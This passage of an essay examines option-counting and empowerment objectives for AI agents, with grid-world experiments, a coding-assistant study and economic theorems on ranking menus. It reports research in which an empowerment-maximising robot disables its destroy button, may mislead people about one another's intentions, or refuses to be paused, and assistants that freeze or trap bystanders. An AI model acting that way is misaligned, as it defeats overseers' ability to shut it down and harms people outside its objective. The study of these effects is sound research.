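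Dodig-Crnkovic bases her main objection on von Foerster's view that ethics must stay implicit. In the Paris lecture, von Foerster starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that ethics cannot be put into words, and resolves to speak so that ethics is present in whatever he discusses without becoming a sermon. He compares ethics to an underground river that carries language and action along. For him, it becomes visible through metaphysics, by which he means deciding undecidable questions, and through *dialogics*, the use of language to reach other people.

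Dodig-Crnkovic assigns FSX to the first of these. She calls it a metaphysical mechanism that also needs dialogue, because only people who talk to one another can settle which of many choices are good. She makes a similar point about simulation in general. Computer models were useful during the Covid-19 pandemic because of their connection to the real epidemic, and how freely the agents inside a model could explore its state space had no bearing on whether the model gave an adequate answer.

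The demand that ethics stay implicit poses little problem in itself for FSX. Von Foerster objected to preaching, and a robot can leave a doorway clear without preaching. He did not object to computation either. Dodig-Crnkovic herself points out that he used the word for any operation that transforms, rearranges or orders things or symbols, and that he regarded life itself as computation in this sense. Her demand for dialogue is harder to meet, and the clearer definitions in the 2020 reply cannot meet it, because no definition of "state" or "option" determines whether B's rooms should matter to A. The couriers' designers would have to discuss that with the people who use the lift.

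### What the machine leaves out

Nadin's *Foresight AND Hindsight*, the harshest commentary, denies that an FSX program has anything to do with ethics or even foresight. Nadin compares the algorithm to the tree search in a chess program and its final step to Python's `max()` function, which returns the largest item in a list. He sees no intelligence in this because the program does not understand what it is counting. He also distinguishes prediction, which extends a pattern in past data, from anticipation, in which a living thing acts on its surroundings and learns from what happens. He thinks the article's examples contain only prediction because none of the programs has agency.

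His title corrects the article's, and von Foerster's writing supports the correction. In the preface to *Understanding Understanding*, von Foerster argues that a living thing has no use for a mere store of past events, since it will never meet the past again and needs to know what to expect, but he concludes that it needs memory, hindsight and foresight together. An FSX agent that learns its map from earlier moves uses the past in this way, so the article's title draws a sharper contrast than the method requires.

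Nadin also argues that nobody could ever prove that FSX corresponds to the imperative, because living things are too complex for any complete model and the choices open to people keep multiplying, so no program can list them all. But people cannot list all their choices either, so the same objection would rule them out, even though von Foerster addressed the imperative to them.

His remark that algorithmic computation is "decidable by definition" is more damaging, because von Foerster's own distinction between decidable and undecidable questions then counts against the article. Once a designer has fixed the map, the states and the horizon, the question of which exit leaves the courier more states within reach has a definite answer, just as the question about 3,396,714 does. By von Foerster's account, choosing the framework already settles such a question, so working out the answer is not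 a choice. The courier therefore does not exercise the freedom that von Foerster thought made people responsible. The open questions were which differences between states matter, how far ahead to look and whether to count B's rooms, and the responsibility lies with whoever decided them beforehand.

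## Agents that keep other agents' options open

A designer who wants agent A to keep agent B's options open can have A count the states B could reach instead of its own. A still predicts where each of its own actions leads, but then counts how many states B could reach from there.

Suppose a door now separates the hospital's lobby from its hall, and it stays open only while somebody stands at its switch in ward A. A nurse is in the lobby and the courier is in the hall. With a horizon of two steps, the courier's own count for each move is the number of rooms within one more step. The nurse's count is the number of rooms she could reach in two steps if the courier stayed put after that move.

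| Courier's move | Courier's own rooms | Nurse's rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 4 | 2 |
| Go to the switch in ward A | 2 | 6 |
| Go to ward B | 2 | 2 |
| Go to the pharmacy | 2 | 2 |

Under ordinary FSX, the courier stays in the hall. If it instead counts the rooms the nurse can reach, it goes to ward A and holds the door open. The courier cannot use the open door itself, because the door shuts as soon as the courier leaves the switch. It also does not know whether the nurse is heading for the pharmacy, ward B or nowhere.

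### Measuring another agent's choice

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, built simulated helpers of this kind. They call the agent that receives the help the *leader*. The helper looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, C_L(s_t)$$

where $C_L(s_t)$ is the leader's choice in state $s_t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. They measure choice in three ways:

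- *Discrete choice* is the number of different states the leader might be in after $n$ steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action. It is quick to calculate because it looks only one step ahead.

The helper's own position is part of the shared state, so a helper could raise the entropy by moving at random. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent this by calculating the leader's entropy for a known sequence of helper actions. They do not exclude randomness from the world. A helper that steered the leader into the faulty cell, where every move has a random result, would raise the leader's entropic choice while taking away its control.

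Maximising the leader's empowerment would avoid this fault, but Franzmeyer and colleagues do not use it because it requires a list of the leader's possible actions and access to a simulator. A helper can estimate entropic choice by watching the leader.

All three measures depend on what the leader is likely to do as well as on what it could do, so a leader that has settled on a course scores low even if it has many options. A leader that is equally likely to take any of five actions has an immediate choice of 2.32 bits. If it takes one of them 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other four, its immediate choice falls to 0.67 bits, although all five actions are still available.

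### Doors, apples and a game of tag

In Franzmeyer and colleagues' first test, which resembles the hospital door example, the leader has to pass through a door to reach an apple, and the door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The researchers trained the leader first, fixed its policy and then trained the helper, whose only reward was an estimate of how much choice the leader had. They tried look-aheads of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. The helper learned to stand on the switch with a long look-ahead and the higher discount factor, but did nothing useful with a short look-ahead and the lower factor.

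In another grid, the apple was at the end of a dead-end passage that the leader could enter without help. With a short look-ahead and the higher discount factor, the helper blocked the entrance. The leader has few moves inside the passage, so keeping it out raised the leader's estimated choice but denied it the apple. With a long look-ahead, the helper stayed out of the way.

The comparison method was Assistance via Empowerment, published by Du and colleagues in 2020, which uses a simulator to maximise a person's empowerment. It opened the door with look-aheads of two to five steps and left the passage free with one or two, so only a look-ahead of two passed both tests. The length of the look-ahead matters as much here as it did at the junction between the small room and the large hall, but here a bad setting harms someone other than the agent.

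The next test was a foraging game in which two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to eat it. The helper received no reward for apples, but the leader got about as many as it did with a partner rewarded for foraging, and far more than with a partner that acted randomly or tried to visit varied states.

In a game of tag, three pursuers chased the leader while three helpers moved to intercept them. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers were rewarded for keeping the leader's options open than when they were penalised for each catch. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the helpers receive a signal about the leader's options at every step, but receive a penalty only after a catch.

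These are good results for a measure that doesn't refer to apples or catches, but the helpers had more information than a real assistant would. In the foraging and tag experiments, the program took action probabilities directly from the leader's neural network. Training had made the leader spread its actions over things worth having, so those probabilities also reflected its goals. In the foraging game, for instance, the leader's immediate choice is high when it has several apples to approach. The helper's reward therefore depended indirectly on the leader's goal, even though the helper was never told what it was.

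In an extra experiment without a map, a helper received one unit each of resources X, Y and Z every round and could give each unit to either of two consumers or discard it. One consumer used X and Y, the other Y and Z. Attempts to consume a resource failed 34% of the time with a helper that handed out units at random, 8% with one rewarded for avoiding failures, and 7% to 8% with the helpers that maximised choice. Both consumers wanted Y, but unused units carried over to the next round, so the helper seldom had to favour one consumer for long.

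### An assistant that stops at the decision

The probabilities of a person's actions are not known in advance, so later researchers looked for estimates that work on ordinary data. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposed training assistants to maximise the influence of a person's actions on later states, with an algorithm that scales to complex environments. Its measure, *effective empowerment*, drops the maximum from the original definition, so a person with fixed habits scores low even if she could do many other things.

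Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. The method, called Empower, trains a language model to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make:

1. It takes a program that a person wrote and cuts it at a random point.
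2. It uses a language model to estimate how likely the person's next words and symbols were, given everything before the cut.
3. It keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to produce that continuation.

Suppose the threshold is 50%. If the next three symbols each have a probability of 90%, their combined probability is 73%, so the training example includes them. If the fourth has a probability of 30%, the combined probability falls to 22%, so the example ends after the third. The program could have continued in several ways at the fourth symbol, and the assistant learns to leave that choice to the programmer.

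In a study, 18 people preferred the Empower assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. Ellis and colleagues also had a language model play the programmer on difficult coding problems. The model's success rate was on average 192% higher with Empower than with an assistant given ordinary training on human-written code.

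The study is small, but it tested the idea on people doing real work, which none of the grid experiments did. It is a less direct test of counting options, because the method never estimates which programs the person could go on to write. It assumes that predictable text involves no decision, which can be wrong. A default setting that most programmers copy without thinking is highly predictable, but a particular programmer may need to change it.

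### The person who is not being helped

People who share a building can get in each other's way. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, an assistant and a *bystander* on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 layouts in each row.

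| What the assistant can do | It maximises the user's empowerment | It infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes, which it could not pull back, towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but left it there, because the user's goals never appeared in that corner.

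The 96% figure comes from assistants that inferred the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop the interference. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to do so, because its forecasts assumed that the bystander would move at random.

The rates near half are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues count any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could produce a drop in about half the layouts by chance. The individual layouts are better evidence that an assistant can harm a bystander left out of its objective.

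### Two keys and two people

As with the lift, adding the bystander to the objective raises the question of how to weigh one party's options against another's. Suppose the courier holds the keys to two locked wings, each with 16 rooms, and must hand them to Ann and Ben. Ann can enter every room. Ben uses a wheelchair, and only three rooms in each wing have doors wide enough for him. Without a key, Ann can reach 8 rooms and Ben can reach 2. A key given to one of them is unavailable to the other.

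| Who gets the keys | Ann's rooms | Ben's rooms | Sum of counts | Sum of logarithms (bits) | Smaller count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both to Ann | 40 | 2 | **42** | 6.32 | 2 |
| One each | 24 | 5 | 29 | **6.91** | 5 |
| Both to Ben | 8 | 8 | 16 | 6.00 | **8** |

Each rule picks a different row. Summing the counts gives Ann both keys, because she gets more rooms out of each.

If the courier maximises the sum of the logarithms, it weighs proportional changes in Ann's and Ben's room counts. Moving one key from Ann to Ben cuts her rooms by 40% and multiplies his by 2.5, which raises the sum. Moving the other key as well would cut her remaining rooms to a third and multiply his by only 1.6, which would lower the sum, so the courier leaves them with one key each. If the courier instead maximises the smaller count, it moves both keys. This makes the counts equal, with Ann losing 32 rooms and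 Ben gaining 6.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the option count, so adding up two people's empowerment is equivalent to applying the middle rule. Yang and colleagues tried such a joint objective on 110 layouts. An assistant that helped only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights were arbitrary.

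Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive their rule from axioms. They first measure each person's power as

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $C_g$ is the probability that person $h$ would attain goal $g$ if she had it, discounted for delay. The sum covers every goal she might have. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1 and favours reliable options. With $\zeta = 2$, two goals that she can attain for certain are worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth 0. They then combine the individual scores:

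$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The parameter $\xi > 0$ determines how strongly the formula protects those with the least power. If every room is a goal that Ann or Ben can attain with certainty and without delay, $I_h$ is the logarithm of the room count. With $\xi = 1$, giving each person one key scores 2.05 and giving Ben both scores 2.00, so Ann keeps a key. With $\xi = 2$, the scores are 4.58 and 5.00, so Ben gets both. The decision switches at $\xi \approx 1.15$.

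As $\xi$ approaches zero, the formula ranks outcomes as the sum of logarithms does, and when $\xi$ is very high, it ranks them only by how the worst-off person fares. No permitted value of $\xi$ reproduces the plain sum of counts, which would give Ann both keys.

This protection is so strong that, with $\xi = 2$, the robot could never justify reducing one person from two certain options to one, even by giving unlimited options to three others who have two each. Heitzig and Potham concede that such requirements may seem extreme, but defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights. The rule would sometimes be impractical in a hospital, since almost any rearrangement of rooms takes an option away from somebody.

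### Helping without knowing the goal

The main argument for this approach is that people's goals are hard to find out. People change their minds, and the same behaviour can fit several goals, so an assistant that guesses may work efficiently towards the wrong goal. But many goals share requirements. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay in favour of the approach, suggests that people with very different values would all want more health, wealth and power, at least as options. Franzmeyer and colleagues also cite Turner and colleagues' theorem on why most reward functions favour the larger set of futures.

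The theorem covers most goals, but a helper works for a particular person, whose goal may be an exception. In the dead-end grid, the leader wanted the one apple that its helper's objective made hard to reach. Sixteen extra rooms don't help Ann if she never intends to enter them, yet they counted against Ben. A longer look-ahead stopped the blocking in the dead-end grid, but it would not help the courier identify which rooms Ann cares about.

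A model of how people make mistakes helps somewhat. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives a robot the wrong order 10% of the time, and obeying is irreversible. If the robot asks her to confirm once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants rises from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because she may make a mistake while confirming.

Their robot also limits the number of items it offers her, since she is more likely to pick the wrong one from a long menu. But with $\zeta = 2$, the best menu in their model is still so long that she picks the wrong item nearly half the time.

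A robot that protects a person's options can also overrule her. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a button that destroys it. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button, because the robot's help is part of the person's power and destruction would end that help for good. It usually leaves the pause button working. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a robot might mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them to coordinate. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which tested a related objective in a small grid world, also lists manipulation and refusing to be paused among the possible effects, and calls for tests with real people in large environments.

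Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gives all goals equal weight at first, then more weight to those that the person's behaviour makes likely. This would answer much of the complaint about rooms Ann never enters. It would also require the robot to infer the person's goals, which the approach was meant to avoid, though a wrong guess would do less damage if the robot never dropped the other goals entirely.

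Someone has to decide whose options count in the sum, because learning more about Ann's goals would not settle whether Ben belongs in it. Yang and colleagues point out that a robot may not know what actions each bystander could take. Ryo, in the LessWrong post *optionality approach to ethics*, would include other species and would rule out options that reduce the options of others, such as a cheap kit for building nuclear weapons at home. The kit is an easy case, but Ann's key also reduces Ben's options, and booking a meeting room reduces the options of anyone else who could have used it. Banning all such options would leave people with very few, so a designer has to decide, by some means other than counting rooms, which losses are ordinary competition and which are harm.

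## Whether more options are always better

Each key added sixteen rooms to Ann's option count, whether or not she would ever enter them. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s in work on how to rank *menus*, also called opportunity sets. A menu is the set of outcomes still open to a chooser after a first decision. In a world without chance, an FSX agent takes the action that gives it the menu with the most states.

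### A theorem that leads to counting

Suppose Ann is a nurse who visits patients at home. Tonight she books vehicles for tomorrow, and in the morning she will take one of them. Her menu is the set of vehicles she has booked. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, propose three axioms for ranking such menus by the freedom they offer:

1. *Indifference.* All menus with a single item rank equally. A car alone ranks the same as a bicycle alone, because neither gives Ann a choice.
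2. *Expansion.* Adding a second item to a one-item menu makes it better.
3. *Independence.* Adding the same new item to two menus leaves their ranking unchanged, and so does removing an item they share.

They prove that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three. For any menus $A$ and $B$,

$$A \succeq B \iff |A| \ge |B|$$

where $\succeq$ means "offers at least as much freedom as" and the vertical bars again denote a count.

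The proof builds up from small menus:

- **One item.** All one-item menus tie, by indifference.
- **Two items.** Compare {car, bicycle} with {van, scooter}. A car alone ties with a van alone, so after a bicycle joins each menu, {car, bicycle} ties with {van, bicycle}. A bicycle alone ties with a scooter alone, so after a van joins each, {van, bicycle} ties with {van, scooter}. All pairs therefore tie. By expansion, {car, bicycle} beats {car}, so every pair beats every single item.
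- **Three items.** Swapping one item at a time shows in the same way that all menus of three tie. Since {car, bicycle} beats {car}, adding a van to both shows that {car, bicycle, van} beats {car, van}. Every menu of three therefore beats every pair.

The same steps work for menus of any size, so menus are ranked by their number of options. This makes the theorem the most direct support for FSX in economics. But Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle", and most later writers have taken the theorem as a reason to look for a fault in the axioms.

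Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms to find out which one matters most. If adding a second item to a menu need not improve it, only one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus tie. He then also dropped the part of independence about removing items, which is harder to defend than the rest. Suppose Ann prefers a scooter to a bicycle but would take a car over either. She may reasonably see no difference between {car, scooter} and {car, bicycle}, yet independence would then require her to rank the scooter and the bicycle equally once the car is removed from both menus.

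Without that part, the axioms also permit a capped count, in which items beyond some number add nothing. On the 10 by 10 grid, an agent with a horizon of three and a cap of nine would leave the corner, but after two steps it would have no reason to go further. Indifference holds in all these versions, and Foster concludes that it is the key axiom.

### Three bad options

The economist Amartya Sen objected to the indifference axiom, which ranks all one-option menus equally. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2004), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, quote his example of a man who wants to walk home from the office. In one case he can only hop home on one leg, and in the other he can only walk. The axiom ranks these cases equally, but Sen thinks it "absurd" to say that the man has as much effective freedom when he can only hop as when he can only walk.

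Foster adapts another of Sen's examples, in which one menu holds a "great", a "terrific" and a "wonderful" option, and the other a "bad", an "awful" and a "dismal" one. Counting options ranks the two menus equally, since each has three. This tie also comes from indifference, because the proof turns the good menu into the bad one by swapping one item at a time and treats every swap as neutral. Expansion has a similar problem, since permission to hop as well as walk adds nothing for a man who would never hop.

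A defender of counting can reply that the amount of freedom and its value are separate questions, a distinction Barberà and colleagues credit to van Hees. The three bad options would then provide as much freedom as the good ones, but the freedom would be worth less. This may justify using the count to measure freedom, but it does not justify FSX, which uses the count to choose actions. A courier using FSX would be drawn to three flooded corridors as strongly as to three dry ones. Designers usually prevent this by removing the worst states in advance, as Charlesworth and Turner did with collisions, but the remaining states all count the same.

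Whether more options are better also depends on why choice is valued. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), Sen separates the intrinsic value of freedom from its instrumental role, and Foster says that Pattanaik and Xu were mainly concerned with intrinsic value. Barberà and colleagues trace one argument for valuing choice to John Stuart Mill, who held that choosing develops a person's faculties, and another to Robert Nozick, who held that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to a plan. Both arguments support leaving Ann with choices of her own, but they give a courier robot little reason to increase the number of its own options, which matter mainly for what it will do with them.

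### Two cars of different colours

Suppose Ann has booked a white car and can add either a grey car of the same model or a bicycle. She will have two options either way, but most people would say the bicycle gives her more choice.

If she doesn't care about colour, the example counts against expansion, because the grey car adds no choice. It also counts against independence, even for someone who accepts the other two axioms. A grey car alone ties with a bicycle alone. Independence requires the tie to remain when the white car is added to both menus, but one menu then has two nearly identical cars and the other has a car and a bicycle. Under independence, it makes no difference how similar a new item is to the items already on the menu.

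One remedy is to measure the diversity of the options instead of their number. Foster describes a spatial approach by Klemisch-Ahlert that looks at the options' characteristics, or how dissimilar they are. In a simple version, Ann could group similar vehicles and count the groups. The two cars would then score one, and a car and a bicycle would score two. Somebody still has to decide what makes vehicles similar, just as a designer has to decide whether ten tiles in a corner are ten states or one.

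Menus with infinitely many items need a different measure, because counting items cannot distinguish between them. Barberà and colleagues report that Pattanaik and Xu later proposed axioms for this case, and that ranking menus by volume satisfies them. For a robot on an open floor, the equivalent of volume would be the area within its reach. Dividing a cell into ten tiles does not change its area, so it would not affect the choices of a robot that compared areas.

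The volume of a set of options depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose one vehicle can travel at any speed from 10 to 20 kilometres an hour and another at any speed from 40 to 50. Both ranges are 10 kilometres an hour wide. In minutes per kilometre, the slow vehicle's range runs from 3 to 6 and the fast one's from 1.2 to 1.5, so the slow vehicle appears to offer ten times as much choice.

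### Options that a reasonable person might choose

The economists Jones and Sugden instead start from the preferences that reasonable people might have in the chooser's position, an approach that Barberà and colleagues describe in detail. An item is *significant* on a menu if at least one of those people would prefer it to everything else there. Adding a significant item should improve the menu, and adding an insignificant one should make no difference.

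These two principles seem modest, but they conflict with indifference whenever all reasonable people prefer one option to another. Take walking and hopping:

- {walk, hop} beats {hop}, because walking is a significant addition.
- {hop} ties with {walk}, by indifference.
- {walk} ties with {walk, hop}, because hopping is an insignificant addition.

Together, the two ties make {hop} equal to {walk, hop}, which contradicts the first line. Sen would give up indifference. Sugden questions the principle about significant additions, at least for people who value choice because it exercises their judgment. If someone has three options that are hard to compare and gains a fourth that is obviously best, she no longer needs to use her judgment to choose.

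Pattanaik and Xu later proposed counting only the items that at least one reasonable person would rank best on the menu. This removes hopping from {walk, hop}, but the menu of three bad options still scores three, because each might be some reasonable person's favourite among them. A second version of the rule also removes any item that every reasonable person would consider worse than something on the other menu, so the good menu scores three and the bad menu scores zero.

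The two cars remain a problem under both versions, because a reasonable person who doesn't care about colour ranks the white and grey cars joint best, so both count. Jones and Sugden's stricter test would count the grey car as an addition to the white one only if some reasonable person preferred grey.

A designer could apply this approach to the courier by listing the orders the hospital might plausibly send. The robot would then ignore rooms that none of those orders would send it to. The list would contain no probabilities, but it would still include information about the robot's purpose, which a plain count doesn't require.

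### Kreps on flexibility

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, explains why somebody might want a longer menu even if only the final result matters to her. Ann does not know tonight what she will want in the morning. She can therefore value a menu by the best item it offers under each taste she might have, added up over the tastes:

$$V(A) = \sum_{t} \max_{x \in A} u_t(x)$$

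Here $u_t(x)$ is the utility of item $x$ if she turns out to have taste $t$. If some tastes are more likely than others, we can scale up the utilities for the more likely ones.

Suppose Ann is equally likely to want rest or exercise. Each car is worth 9 to her if she wants rest and 1 if she wants exercise. An electric bicycle is worth 7 either way.

| Booking | Items | Best for rest | Best for exercise | Total |
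|---|---|---|---|---|
| White car | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Electric bicycle | 1 | 7 | 7 | **14** |
| White car, grey car | 2 | 9 | 1 | **10** |
| White car, electric bicycle | 2 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| All three | 3 | 9 | 7 | 16 |

The formula ranks the bicycle alone above the two cars, even though the bicycle is only one option. The grey car adds nothing once Ann has the white one, so the formula handles duplicates without a separate measure of similarity. It also accounts for quality, which was Sen's concern.

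Being able to choose between the car and the bicycle is worth more to Ann than having either alone. If she knew which she would prefer, the choice would be worth only as much as that option. Kreps treats this pattern as characteristic of a preference for flexibility.

His theorem identifies the rankings of menus that the formula can produce. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must place a menu at least as high as any part of that menu. If an addition doesn't improve a menu, it must also not improve that menu once other items have been added. Anyone whose ranking meets these conditions chooses as if she were adding up the value of a menu's best item under each taste on some list of possible future tastes.

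Ranking sets of options by the number of items they contain also meets the conditions. This ranking results from a list with one taste for each item, under which that item is worth 1 and every other item is worth 0. Counting is therefore a special case of the formula in Kreps's theorem, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to the many other rankings that fit the formula.

In Kreps's model, different lists of tastes can fit the same rankings of menus, so Ann's rankings do not show which tastes she has in mind. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the model to a richer set of choices and shows that the list is then essentially unique. It also allows a person to sometimes prefer a smaller menu as a form of commitment. If Ann wants to cycle but expects to give in and drive, she may be better off without a car in the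 booking. Neither the count nor Kreps's original conditions allow an extra option to do harm in this way.

### Who makes the later choice

Kreps's formula assumes that Ann picks the best vehicle herself in the morning. Foster points out that a longer menu can be worse when the item is selected in another way. If the booking office gives Ann one of her vehicles at random, adding the white car to the electric bicycle lowers her total from 14 to 12. If a malicious colleague learns her taste and gives her the vehicle she wants least, her total falls to 8. A count of states has the same weakness at the faulty cell on the grid, where one of 100 landing places is picked at random.

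Ann may also be certain of her taste but unsure which vehicles will be available. Barberà and colleagues describe a model by Barberà and Grodal in which some items may disappear before the final choice. A restaurant, for instance, may run out of a dish on its menu.

In such cases, duplicates are useful. Suppose Ann wants rest, a working car is worth 9 to her, and each car has a 20% chance of being off the road, independently of the others. One car is worth 7.2 on average. A second adds 1.44, and a third adds only 0.29. If the only risk were snow that stopped all the cars at once, the second would add nothing.

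For rankings without ties, this model requires only that every added item improve the menu. It therefore gives a reason to keep spare routes through a building. Unlike a plain count of options, it does not imply that each extra route is worth as much as the one before.

### Waiting for information

Keeping options open can also be useful when the chooser expects to learn something. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this case for projects that irreversibly damage the environment. They introduced *quasi-option value*, the extra expected value of delaying an irreversible act when information will arrive in the meantime.

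Suppose a hospital can build a car park on its garden, but could never restore the garden afterwards. The car park would be worth 2 in the first year and 6 in the second. The garden is worth nothing in the first year. In the second year it is worth 12 if it helps patients recover and 0 if it does not, and the two possibilities are equally likely. At the end of the first year, a study will establish whether it helps.

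| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Wait, then ignore the study | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait, then follow the study | 0 | 9 | **9** |

If the manager ignores the study, the garden and the car park are both worth 6 on average in the second year, so she should build now and collect the extra 2. If she follows the study, she keeps the garden when it is worth 12 and builds the car park when the garden is worth 0, for an average of 9. The quasi-option value is 9 − 6 = 3. This is more than the 2 she gives up by delaying, so she should wait.

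This value depends on how accurate the study is. If the study is right only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 7.8 and the manager should build now. With no study, the quasi-option value is zero. It would also be zero if the garden could never be worth more than 6, because no finding would then stop her from building.

An option count gives the same answer in all these cases. Waiting leaves two possible results for the second year and building leaves one, so a manager who counts them always waits. The count doesn't measure the hidden cost that an irreversible act can have. If she added ten more possible uses for the plot, all worth less than the car park, the count for waiting would rise but the quasi-option value would stay the same.

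### When one menu contains another

Most of these approaches agree that a menu containing everything on another menu is at least as good, provided Ann can choose freely and does not need to guard against temptation. Kreps requires this of any preference for flexibility, and simply counting the options satisfies it too. Comparing menus by their number of items when neither menu contains the other also requires assuming that the items are interchangeable.

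Foster offers a cautious way to compare such menus without probabilities. One menu offers at least as much *effective freedom* as another if its best item is at least as good as the other's best under every taste the chooser might have. The menu of the white car and the electric bicycle passes this test against the two cars. The electric bicycle alone can't be ranked against the two cars, because it is better for exercise but worse for rest. The fewer tastes Ann can rule out, the fewer menus the test can rank. If she might have any taste at all, one menu passes against another only if it includes every item on the other.

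Such clear cases are rare for FSX. On the 10 by 10 grid, even the first step out of the corner means that a cell on the other wall can no longer be reached within the next two steps. In the hospital, the five rooms that the courier can reach through the hall do not include the charging bay, so containment cannot determine which exit is better. FSX favours the hall because it counts reachable rooms and gives a ward, a pharmacy and a charging bay the same value.

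## How the rule differs from maximising expected utility

Giving a ward, a pharmacy and a charging bay the same value looks like a judgement about utility. A sceptic could therefore argue that FSX is a special case of expected-utility maximisation in which the agent gets its utility from having options.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Some utility function fits any agent's behaviour. Suppose a courier robot follows future state maximisation for a whole shift. If the exact history of what it did has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0, the robot maximised expected utility. A robot that drove in circles all day would also maximise expected utility under a function built the same way from its own history. Such a function only records what the robot did, so nobody can use it to predict or design the robot's next move.

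*Great Expectations. Part II* presents a generalised form of expected utility as a universal decision rule. It replaces probabilities with a broader measure of plausibility and includes components other than utilities and plausibilities in the decision problem. Showing that future state maximisation fits this framework would tell us little, because a universal rule can represent competing decision rules too.

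The comparison is more useful if utilities attach only to final outcomes, such as the room where the courier ends up. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* explains that an expected-utility maximiser then ranks each branch of the tree by the best prospect it can obtain there. If it wants to be in the pharmacy, it values a branch that leads to the pharmacy and ward A as much as one that leads only to the pharmacy. An FSX agent counts two rooms in the first branch and one in the second.

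In symbols, for a known utility function $u$ and two menus $A$ and $B$ with no items in common,

$$u(A\cup B)=\max\{u(A),u(B)\}\qquad\text{but}\qquad |A\cup B|=|A|+|B|$$

No choice of utilities for the rooms makes an expected-utility maximiser with a known goal behave like a future state maximisation (FSX) agent. The maximiser ranks choices by their expected results, while the FSX agent ranks them by the future options they leave open. The two can agree only if the maximiser is unsure of its goal, as in Kreps's theorem.

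### Deriving the count from ignorance about the goal

Suppose the courier must make its first move before its order arrives. There are $N$ possible goals, one for each room, and all are equally likely. If the courier can get to the right room in the time left, it earns 1, and otherwise it earns 0. With $k$ steps left, being in state $s$ is then worth

$$EU(s)=\sum_{g}\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbf{1}[g\in R_k(s)]=\frac{|R_k(s)|}{N}$$

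where $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if goal $g$ is within reach and 0 if it is not. Since $N$ is the same for every action, the action with the highest expected utility is also the one with the highest option count. In the six-room hospital with a horizon of two, the hall is worth 5/6 and the charging bay 2/6.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) models a similar situation as a game between a person and an AI system. The system does not know its objective until the person reveals it. In the meantime, it maximises its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives.

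In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) use almost the same derivation to discourage agents from doing unnecessary damage. They assume that after its current task the agent will be given a second task of reaching a goal state drawn with equal probability from all possible states. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer complete any future task that involves the vase, so it loses expected reward.

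Their version also takes distance into account. A goal $n$ steps away is worth $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is again a discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, the hall is worth more than the charging bay (0.90 against 0.82) because the courier can reach most rooms sooner from the hall. The plain count gave these two exits the same score when the horizon was four. The discounted version has no fixed horizon, so the hall still scores higher.

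The derivation depends on several premises. The table shows what happens to the undiscounted values when one of them changes.

| Change | Charging bay | Hall | Better exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.83 | Hall |
| 80% of orders are for the bay and 20% for the pharmacy | 0.80 | 0.20 | Bay |
| An order for the bay is worth 5, others 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | Bay |
| Entering the hall costs 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.23 | Bay |
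| The courier never learns its goal | 0.17 | 0.17 | Tie |

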